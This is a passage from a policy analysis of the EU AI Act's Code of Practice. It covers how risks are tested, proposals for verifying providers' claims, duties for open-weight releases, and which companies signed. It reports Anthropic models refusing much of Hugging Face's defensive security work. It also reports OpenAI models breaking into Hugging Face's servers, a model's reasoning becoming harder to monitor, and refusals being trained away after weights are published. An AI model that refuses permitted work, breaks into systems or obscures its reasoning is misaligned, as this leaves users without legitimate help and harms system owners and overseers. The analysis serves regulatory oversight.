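| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
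| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Most of it comes from questions labelled as hallucination tests, which include ordinary factual questions because the model might answer them wrongly. Only about 0.3% of the questions concern the ability to manipulate people. The researchers also added up the labels for each risk, so a question with two labels can count twice. The figure for loss of control has a similar problem, since 813 of the 844 questions are about misalignment, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories.

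The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. The team left out programming benchmarks, although programming skill is closely related to cyber offence. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which their own overview lists as tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from specialists such as METR. The study therefore shows that high scores on these general benchmarks are almost no evidence about three of the four compulsory risks and weak evidence about manipulation, not that developers fail to test for dangerous capabilities. To use the "similarly safe" exception, a provider needs specialised benchmarks, and the AI Office should reject a comparison based on MMLU.

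Developers' reports have since moved beyond general benchmarks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, covers the model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can monitor its reasoning. For the largest companies, the harder problem now is comparing tests that each company designs and scores in its own way.

### Are the provider's own statements enough?

Critics object that a provider designs its own tests, judges the results and decides when it has tested enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI regulatory framework worldwide defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a company meets the standard. It also cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves under the AI Act without independent technical scrutiny. Ebers's claim is too strong for signatories with a new frontier model, which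 normally need external evaluators, but those evaluators do not set the risk tiers or decide whether to release the model.

Martino Lena gives an example of how much a scoring rule can matter. In a capability test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to do a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model could do it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, a cautious choice because it may overstate the danger. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 25 and fails 45. It scores 55% by OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. Under the invented company's tiers in the hospital example, a score of 55% would limit access to vetted security teams, while 30% would allow a general release with special safeguards.

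The same system card reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better tests could measure that loss more precisely, but they can't determine how much is acceptable.

One argument for self-assessment is that providers know their models best. They have the training data, the internal records and the engineers who built the model, so they would notice things that an outside team with a month of access will miss. This is a good reason to make providers do most of the testing, but a weaker reason to let them judge the results alone, because they lose money if they delay the release.

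Providers also have to give the AI Office far more information than they publish, which makes careless or selective reporting riskier. But the office needs staff who can read the documents and know what to ask. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. If 30 models were covered, that would be little more than one person per model, even if the unit did nothing else. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

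The threat of fines is the other main safeguard. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This should deter a provider from inventing a test result, but only if it thinks someone might find out. Fines do less to deter optimistic assessments. A provider that assumes an unskilled attacker, or stops testing after the minimum time, may have made a poor judgment without making a false statement. The Commission would then have to prove that the assessment itself was inadequate, which is harder.

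### Proposals for stronger checks

Several proposals from 2026 would reduce the AI Office's dependence on what providers tell it. They address different parts of the problem and differ greatly in cost.

The proposal that would take the least effort is Martino Lena's public taxonomy of safety decisions. The AI Office would maintain a list of the points in a model's life at which a company has to make a value judgment, from identifying risks to monitoring the released model. These might include how to score refusals, when to stop testing, and how much loss of monitorability to accept. Every provider would state what it decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then see if one company treats refusals differently from the others and ask why. Martino Lena would add the taxonomy at the next revision of the Code, but the AI Office could start sooner by sending every signatory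 the same list of questions, since signatories must already give it their key decisions on request.

The taxonomy would make choices comparable, but it would not show whether a provider had carried them out as described. The signatories of an open letter to the European Council, who include The Future Society, two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

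Checking a developer's reported compute is useful mainly for models near the threshold. A developer that has already notified the AI Office of its model gains little by understating the figure, while one that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may avoid the duties. The AI Office could compare the reported figure with the number of chips the company used and how long they ran. This would work best when a company rents its computing power, because the cloud provider has separate records.

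Verifying test results would help with every covered model. The AI Office would need access to the model, the test code and a secure place to run it, but it would not have to rerun every test. If a provider had misreported 10 of its 50 tests, rerunning 5 chosen at random would have about a 69% chance of uncovering at least one of them, assuming that each rerun gave a clear answer. The Code already lists securely sharing test data and code with the AI Office as one way for a provider to show that its results are reproducible, so this proposal builds on existing practice. Of the three proposals, it would probably do the most to make the threat of fines credible. It would not help with a badly chosen scenario or an overly generous tier, because it checks only whether the reported results are accurate.

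Hungary's proposal goes furthest. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper in October 2026 suggesting a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team could take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks itself, and slow or stop work on a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argues that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. He also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing.

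EU experts working inside a company would see decisions as they were made. For example, they would know if a team had dropped a test after a worrying first result, which might never appear in a Model Report. But these experts would need years of experience at the frontier, and the EU would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them. Sending four people to each of five companies would take 20 experts, about half the current size of the AI safety unit. The experts might also grow too close to the company's staff. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials could hardly work without the consent of the companies and perhaps of the US government.

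The power to stop development is the most difficult part of the plan. It would bring back something close to prior approval, which Chapter V avoids, and would almost certainly require new legislation. Stricter checks have some political support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Mandatory testing, however, is a much weaker measure than letting officials halt a training run. A more realistic first step would be to station observers at companies that agree to it. The observers would report directly to the AI Office but could not stop the work. Anthropic would be a natural place to try this because it has already committed to embedded third-party evaluators.

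## What do the rules ask of a provider that publishes its weights?

A developer that publishes the weights of a covered model has the same four duties as one that keeps them secret, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to covered models. The European Commission states in its FAQ that open-source developers, too, must notify it of such models and take steps to make them safe and secure. However, several of the usual ways of fulfilling the four duties stop working once outsiders have copies of the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and change it.

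### What the exemption lifts

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), the provider of an eligible open-source model doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build the model into their products. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative there to hold its documents and deal with the AI Office. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The consolidated text from Eduverse shows that the Digital Omnibus kept Article 53(2).

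Recitals 102 and 104, which Hannes Snellman reproduces beside the articles, give the reasons. Open models help research and innovation, and a developer that publishes the parameters, architecture and instructions for use has already provided much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to ensure. The copyright duties remain because the weights reveal little about the training data.

The same reasoning explains why the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model lets other people study it, but doesn't mean anyone has tested whether it helps people build weapons. Under Recital 104, openness alone does not excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must still produce the documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint the representative, in addition to its duties under Article 55.

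### Open-weight and open-source

An "open-weight" model is one whose weights people can download. The European Commission's guidelines set further conditions for a "free and open-source" model, covering its licence, price and published information. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider gets no open-source exemption.

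A licence fails this test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses or above a certain number of users. A licence can still pass if it requires people to credit the original developer and share modified versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. For example, it could probably ban weapons development but not use by competitors. The provider can check users' identities before they download the model, but it must not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

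The provider also must not make money from access to the model. It cannot charge a price, require a support contract, offer the model only on a website with paid advertising, or collect personal data for anything except the model's security. It can sell optional support and premium versions. The published information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product, but it need not include the training data.

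Suppose a start-up lets anyone download its model but requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence. The model is open-weight but not open-source, so the start-up has all the ordinary duties in Article 53. If it were a covered model, the start-up would have these duties whatever the licence. The Code of Practice uses a simpler test for its own special rules, which is whether the parameters are publicly available for download.

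### Why timing matters

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can quickly add a filter for every customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can still release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Recital 112 says early notification is especially important for planned open-source releases, because the measures needed for compliance may be harder to implement after release.

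A developer can notify the AI Office before training starts, so the Office may have months to talk to the developer while the weights are still private. The European Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, but its guidelines do not list the planned form of release as something a notification should include. The AI Office may therefore have to ask whether the developer plans to publish the weights, which is when early notice is especially useful. Adding a question about release plans to the notification form would solve this.

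Early notice is also impossible for some models because the provider's duties begin after the weights are public, when its most effective options are gone. The Commission can designate a model because many businesses use it, which may happen long after release. A provider can also publish a model below the compute threshold and cross the threshold later with further training. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but providers cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, such as those of Llama 3.1 405B, which has been available since July 2024.

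### Testing a model that strangers will change

Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by other people. The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues lists the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk. Testers must match the abilities of the attackers in the provider's scenarios. If those attackers will have the weights, they can train the model further, so the testers must do the same. The provider must also estimate how likely its safeguards are to become less effective. Removing safeguards usually takes far too little compute to trigger the one-third rule, so the original provider remains responsible for addressing that risk.

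In the hospital example, the invented company's filter and identity checks made the risk acceptable when it sold access online, but neither would protect a downloaded copy. Suppose the company therefore retrains the model without material on hacking, and the new version breaks into only 2 of the 40 simulated networks, or 5%. Adding the company's margin of 10 percentage points brings the score to 15%, which is in tier 1, which requires only ordinary safeguards.

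The engineers then spend a week training this version on hacking guides from the internet, as a criminal gang could, and it breaks into 8 networks, or 20%. Adding the margin brings the score to 30%, which is in tier 2. That tier requires special cyber safeguards, which users of a downloaded copy can leave out. Under its own rules, the company can't publish the weights, although the first test suggested it could.

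The assessment also has to hold for longer. The company set its margin after an earlier model improved by 8 points in six months, as users built better tools. It can retest a hosted model after six months and tighten access, but people may use published weights for years. Two years of improvement at that rate would add 32 points and bring the score to 52%, in the tier reserved for vetted security teams. Improvement could well slow, but the company would need evidence for that before publishing.

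### Safeguards at the point of use

Under Measure 5.1, how robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the provider distributes the model. Most of the Code's example safeguards offer much weaker protection once the weights are public, because users can leave out filters and train away refusals. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, because a user has to teach the model what it never learned, but the example above shows that this may be possible.

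The Code also suggests limiting access at first by not publishing the weights. The provider can then watch how customers use a hosted version and fix problems before it loses control of the model. This is probably the most useful of the listed measures for an open release, though a few months of ordinary use won't reveal everything a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

A provider can also give safety tools to others. Many people will use a large open model through a cloud company because it needs expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, slightly more than ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. If the provider publishes a good filter, cloud companies can run it for all their customers. This protects against casual misuse, but a determined group can rent the chips or use a compressed version of the model.

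### Monitoring and incident reports

A provider that publishes its weights can't see what people do with their copies of the model, but it can still use several of the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, such as searching public forums and supporting independent research. The Code's suggestion to watch for signs of risk in hidden reasoning applies only to models that people can't download.

Publishing the weights makes it easier to meet the duty to give independent evaluators free access after release, because the Code accepts a public download for this purpose. But a university team may not have the hardware to run a very large model, and the download may not include the version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators must also be able to use. The provider may still have to offer evaluators servers and separate access to that version.

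The monitoring period is less satisfactory because, under the Code's glossary, it ends when the model is retired "from being made available on the market". A developer could argue that it has retired a model by removing the official download page, even if thousands of copies remain in use. The AI Office should reject that reading if others still distribute the model, because the risk continues.

Incident reporting depends even more on information from other people. Providers must review police and media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting problems. The deadlines begin when the provider learns that its model was involved. Suppose a gang uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital in March, and the provider first learns of this in June, after police find the model on a seized laptop.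 The provider then has two days from learning of it to report the disruption of critical infrastructure.

The later reports must include an analysis of the causes and the inputs that the attackers used. A provider that hosts its model may have this information in its logs, but one that publishes its weights has to get it from the police or the victim. The Code allows for this by requiring information only to the best of the provider's knowledge and letting the provider record what is missing. A provider can therefore comply and still learn very little about how people misuse its model.

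### Security, and the exception for weaker models

Under Commitment 6, a provider must protect a model's parameters until it publishes them. This makes sense even for a model that will soon be public, because a thief could release an early version before the provider had finished its safety work, or a model that the provider would have decided to withhold.

The Code is less clear about versions that remain private. A developer might publish a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and privately keep one that doesn't refuse them, for use in testing. The glossary treats both as versions of the same model, so the developer could claim that publishing one ends its duty to protect the other. The better reading is that the duty continues, since stealing the private version would give a thief something the public can't download.

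The exception for models less capable than a downloadable one applies to closed models too. If one company publishes a model that outperforms a competitor's closed model, the competitor no longer has to apply the Code's security measures to its own model. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model when they can download a better one.

That is persuasive only if the public model is better in every way that matters for risk. A closed model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology would still be worth stealing. The test for "similarly safe or safer" models works risk by risk, but Commitment 6 refers only to "capabilities", so a company could compare overall scores instead. Commitment 6 also doesn't require the downloadable model to have passed a risk assessment, and stolen weights posted online might count. One careless release or theft could therefore reduce the security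 duties of many other companies.

Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that relies on the Code's exception should still be able to explain why its remaining protection is adequate.

### Withdrawal

A provider that has to withdraw a hosted model under Measure 4.2 can switch off access. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies, and warn users. It can also change the licence for future downloads, but common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights irrevocably, and a licence does not stop criminals.

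These steps make the model harder to find, and many companies will stop using a model that its developer has declared unsafe. But they don't recover copies that people have already downloaded, and an order from the Commission wouldn't either.

Measure 4.2 also covers risks that are likely to become unacceptable soon. This is its most important part for open weights, because the provider has to act on that forecast before publication. If a developer expects better fine-tuning methods to make its model dangerous within months, it should not publish the weights now with a plan to withdraw them later.

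### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, included a drafting principle that some commitments might need adapting for developers who release their weights freely, because they have different tools for managing risk. The final chapter has no separate rules for these developers, but several provisions that affect them changed.

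| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Order of release | Best efforts to release in stages where necessary, for example with a closed release before an open one | Withholding the parameters at first is one example of a safeguard |
| Strength of safeguards | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Must also be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider distributes the model |
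| Security standard | At least level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state | The provider sets its own goal, which must cover certain attackers |
| End of the security duty | Secure deletion or a *decision* to release the weights | Secure deletion or actual publication |
| Models weaker than a downloadable one | No exception in the security commitment | Exempt from the security commitment |
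| Information from companies that use the model | Best efforts to obtain it where other monitoring is not enough | Signatories recognise the importance of cooperation |
| Using another company's open model as a safe point of comparison | Assumes enough knowledge of any fully open-source model | Assumes it only if the provider has everything needed for a full assessment |

The final text is stricter about safeguards and more lenient about the order of release and monitoring. The change to when the security duty ends is a small improvement, because under the third draft a developer could have stopped protecting the weights on the day it decided to publish them, perhaps weeks before they were public.

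The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the drafters had already dropped a duty to monitor retired models, partly because it seemed hard to carry out for open weights. The difficulty is real, but old open models are also the ones developers control least.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft of the Code's separate copyright chapter exempted open-source developers from having to prohibit uses that infringe copyright. The final version requires them to alert users in the model's documentation that such uses are prohibited, without affecting the open-source licence.

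### Do the rules demand the impossible?

A developer that publishes its weights can object that the Code was written for companies with servers and customer accounts. The developer has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers, and it can't recall the copies they have downloaded. It also has to pay for the same assessment as a company that earns money from every query.

Much of this objection fails because of the Code's wording. Monitoring must be "appropriate", most of the listed methods are examples, and incident reports need to include only what the provider knows. A developer does not breach these rules by lacking information it cannot get. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, welcomed much of the third draft's section on systemic risk, including its attempt to spare developers of derived models from repeating work.

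The objection is much stronger against the requirement that risks be acceptable, which is not flexible in this way. If no safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, a developer can publish only models that are safe enough without safeguards. Above some level of capability, the Code would then rule out open releases. Supporters of open models can reply that people would lose the benefits of these models. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can examine the model in ways that a closed developer might not allow. Withholding a model may also prevent little harm if people can already download one that is just as capable.

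The last point is a good argument for a model well behind the best open ones, and the developer can support it with test results, but it is a poor argument for a model that would be the most capable one available for download. It seems reasonable for the rules to limit publication of that model, since the developer would expose others to a risk that it can't reduce later.

### Who decides on an irreversible release?

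Critics can point out that the developer alone decides whether to release the weights. External evaluators cannot stop a release, and the AI Office may receive the full Model Report on the day the weights are published or up to three weeks later. By then, the report cannot affect copies that people have already made.

Wrongly judging a model safe can do much more damage if the provider publishes the weights than if it hosts the model. In the hospital example, unrestricted access to the original model would cause an estimated €60 million of extra damage a year. If the company hosted the model without safeguards and withdrew it after three months, the damage would be about €15 million. If it published the weights and hospitals needed five years to improve their defences, the damage could reach €300 million, and fining the company would not shorten that period.

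Developers can reasonably reply that they must justify the release in writing, usually after outside tests, and that the AI Office can question them from the time of notification. A closed model can't always be fully withdrawn either, because someone might steal it. And an authority that could refuse publication would still lack agreed criteria for doing so.

This reply shows that there are some checks on the developer's judgment, but it doesn't justify giving open and closed releases the same deadlines. A late report matters much less when the developer can still switch the model off. The next version of the Code could require the full Model Report several weeks before the weights become public. For the most capable models, it could also require a hosted release before the weights are published. The developer would still make the decision, but the AI Office could point out an error while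 there was time to correct it. Until then, a careful developer can take both steps voluntarily.

### When the licence excludes the EU

A developer can try to avoid these duties by forbidding use of its model in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines start from the principle that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the model counts as on the EU market and the original developer is normally its provider.

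If the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of the model in products intended for the EU, the company that builds the model into such a product becomes the provider instead. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, states slightly more cautiously that the developer "may not be considered" the provider.

Suppose a software firm in Milan with 40 employees downloads a covered model whose licence excludes the EU, and uses it in a customer-service product. The firm is now the model's provider, so it has to notify the Commission, assess the four compulsory risks, report incidents and protect the model adequately. It also has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which it has never seen. The developer could also sue it for breaching the licence.

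A firm that becomes the provider of an unchanged model because its developer excluded the EU is in one respect worse off than a company that retrains the model. Recital 109 limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification, but the guidelines contain no such limit for the firm. A bank that uses the model in its own loan-assessment software could also become the provider, even if it doesn't sell the software, because the rule includes systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

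What counts as a clear exclusion is less certain. The guidelines treat uploading a model to a public website for download in the EU as placing it on the market, but they don't specify whether a sentence in the licence excluding the EU is enough if people there can still download the files. A developer has a strong case if it blocks European downloads and refuses European customers, but a weak one if it relies on the licence alone while promoting the model to European companies, because its conduct contradicts the licence. The guidelines also don't address someone in the EU who uploads the files again without building a product.

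The rule ensures that someone is responsible for the model, but often that is the company least able to assess it. In practice, the rule will probably mainly discourage European businesses from using such models. It does much less to prevent misuse, since a criminal in Europe can ignore the licence, and one outside Europe can attack a European hospital without breaching the licence's territorial limits.

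## Must a provider sign the Code, and what have open-weight developers done?

No provider has to sign the Code of Practice. The duties in Article 55 apply to every provider of a covered model, and signing changes only how a provider shows compliance and how the Commission supervises it.

### What a signature is worth in law

Article 55(2) of the Act gives providers three ways to show compliance. They may rely on a code of practice until a European harmonised standard for these duties is published. European standardisation bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

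Article 55(2) gives a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, but not to those that only sign the Code, and Recital 117 makes the same distinction. Some papers on the Act wrongly state that signatories also get the presumption. *Regulating AI Agents* more accurately describes the Code as voluntary guidance on how to comply.

In a dispute, a harmonised standard would protect a provider more than the Code does. Suppose a standard required testers to give a model ten attempts at each hacking task, and a provider did so. The Commission would have to presume that the provider had met the duty the standard covered, and would need good evidence to find otherwise. The Code asks for "appropriate" elicitation, so a signatory that chose ten attempts would have a reasonable argument, but the Commission could still decide that ten was too few. No harmonised standard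 for covered models appears to exist yet, so no provider currently benefits from the presumption.

Article 55(2) refers to relying on a code and does not mention signing one. A company could therefore follow every measure in the Code without signing it, and offer this as its alternative means of compliance. It would have much the same evidence as a signatory but would not get the supervisory treatment the Commission has promised signatories. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it cannot rely on it to demonstrate compliance.

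The European Commission also allows signatories to withdraw from the Code at any time. It will invite them to sign any updated version, so new commitments do not bind them automatically. If the Commission added discrimination to the four compulsory risks, for example, a signatory could refuse to sign the new version and defend its own approach.

### What the Commission promises, and what it expects of everyone else

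The European Commission's main promise in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so a signatory can predict most of the questions it will get. The Commission also promised that, at the start, it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had yet to implement every measure, such as the security measures in Commitment 6.

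Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Article 101 provides a basis for this, since it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

A provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil its legal duties. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. For example, a company that uses an internal red team instead of independent external evaluators would identify this as a gap, then try to show that its team is independent enough and finds as many problems as external evaluators would.

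Such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life. The Commission's reason is that it will know less about how they comply. That is fair for a company that discloses little, but less so for one that submits a thorough gap analysis. Bertuzzi reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. No rule requires them to, but refusing may bring these extra requests, and the Code remains the benchmark even for companies that reject it.

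### The signatories

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed all three chapters:

- **Large US technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **Developers known mainly for their models:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Pleias and WRITER.
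- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA and Open Hippo.

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

The European Commission's list of signatories has changed since the first companies signed. Accexible was at the top of the list in April 2026 but was gone by August. It may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed it for some other reason.

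Providers without a covered model may also sign the safety chapter if they specify which of their models they will apply it to, so a signature does not mean that a company has a covered model. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. Outsiders can't check this claim because there is no public list of covered models.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, a separate code, has far more signatories. Nearly 200 organisations, including Meta, had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). It covers marking and labelling such content, and signing it does not help show compliance with Article 55.

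### Mistral

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, although it had asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. Its largest release since then is Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Mistral opened a public preview of the model on 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

Mistral does not appear to have published the model's training compute or said whether it is a covered model, but the known figures allow a rough estimate of the compute. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 50% utilisation, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days. At 30%, which may be more realistic for a sparse model, it would take about 41 days, and a two-month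 run would reach 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The number of training tokens gives a second check. Mistral's preview announcement gave 49 billion active parameters. A Russian report on the finished release, *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), gives about 52 billion. At 52 billion, the model would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. That is more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3, but less than the 36 trillion Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Large 4 is therefore quite likely to be covered, though neither calculation proves it. The case is weaker for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with 41 billion active parameters, because it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

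If Large 4 is covered, Mistral had to comply from the first day, and the Model Report was due when the preview opened. Even with the Code's 15-business-day extension, the AI Office would have had the full report by 27 October, two days before the weights became public, so the staged release would have given the Office a little time to object.

During those weeks, according to Mistral, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is close to what the Code calls for, but the preview lasted only 17 business days. Unless some testing began earlier, testers had less than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most tests under the Code.

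The model also changed while people were testing it. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Test results from early October could therefore understate what the published version can do. For a covered model, the Code would require Mistral to assess the changed version in full before releasing it.

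Cyber offence is the obvious risk to examine. In the preview, Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, and Mistral says no other model scored higher. Several closed models scored near zero because they refused the task. Antipov reports that Mistral also noticed Large 4 might be able to help with real attacks, though it refused attempts on live targets in the requests the company monitored.

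Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests on average in its cybersecurity tests, so about one in 29 gets through. If repeated attempts were independent of each other, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an even chance of getting an answer. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how well the model performs after someone has trained it not to refuse, which matters more for a downloadable model.

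There is also a good defensive argument for the release. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Nolan reports. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, says nobody can cut customers off from a model once its weights are public. Customers who fear losing access will welcome this, but it means the Commission can't cut off access either.

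Antipov reports that companies need a separate licence to offer Large 4 to others as a hosted service. This condition rules out the open-source exemption, whether or not the model is covered. It could still help with safety, because Mistral could require hosting companies to run a filter and report incidents in return for the licence.

Mistral does not appear to have published a summary of its Safety and Security Framework. That alone does not breach the Code, and the AI Office may have both the Framework and a Model Report for Large 4.

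### OpenAI

OpenAI has signed all three chapters, and in July 2026 it described how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties for new models began to apply.

OpenAI justified the release with its own adversarial test of the larger model. It trained a version to stop refusing dangerous requests, then tried to make that version as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, it trained the model to solve security challenges in a simulated computing environment.

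Neither version reached the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and both did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. The biology version did slightly better than other open models on some tests. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already download. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

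This is the right kind of test for an open release, but OpenAI set the "High" level itself, and later training methods may draw out abilities that its researchers could not. The comparison with other open models is also reassuring only if those models are safe enough, which OpenAI did not have to show.

The Code probably did not require any of this work. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Based on the Commission's figures for that chip, this is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold. The case therefore shows how a signatory can assess an open release, but not how the AI Office would respond to a release that the rules cover.

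### xAI

Because xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, it can rely on the Code for its duties under Article 55 like any other signatory. The European Commission says xAI must show compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. When it announced its decision in July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation.

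In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it described as its best model of the previous year. xAI has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it passes the threshold. If it does, xAI would probably have until August 2027 to comply, because the model was already in use before August 2025. A developer can therefore publish the weights of an older covered model before the law requires it to assess the model's risks.

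### Meta

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Kaplan also warned that the rules would hold back the development and use of advanced models in Europe and disadvantage the companies that make them.

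The Commission replied that the Code was voluntary but "a solid benchmark", and that companies using other means might face closer scrutiny, as The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports. The reply does not address Kaplan's claim that the Code requires more than the Act, which is partly right. Recital 114, for example, mentions internal *or* independent external testing, while the Code normally requires external evaluators as well as the provider's own tests. The Code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk among four roles, which the Act does not.

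Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse to sign. Article 55 is much vaguer than the Code, so a company that rejects the Code has less guidance on what the Commission will accept. Refusing lets Meta choose cheaper or different measures, but Meta must persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

The Act still applies to Meta's models even though Meta refused to sign the Code. Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold, although the Llama 4 models of April 2025 are probably below it. Meta reported 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick, the larger of the two it released, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta distilled Maverick from a much larger unreleased model, but under the guidelines it can leave out the compute used to train that model.

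The Llama 4 licence does not give people who live in the EU or companies based there the right to use its multimodal models, but it lets people in the EU use products that other companies build with those models. The licence therefore probably does not meet the Commission's guidelines, which call for a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion that also covers products intended for the EU. If a US company built Llama 4 into an app and sold the app in the EU, Meta would probably remain the model's provider.

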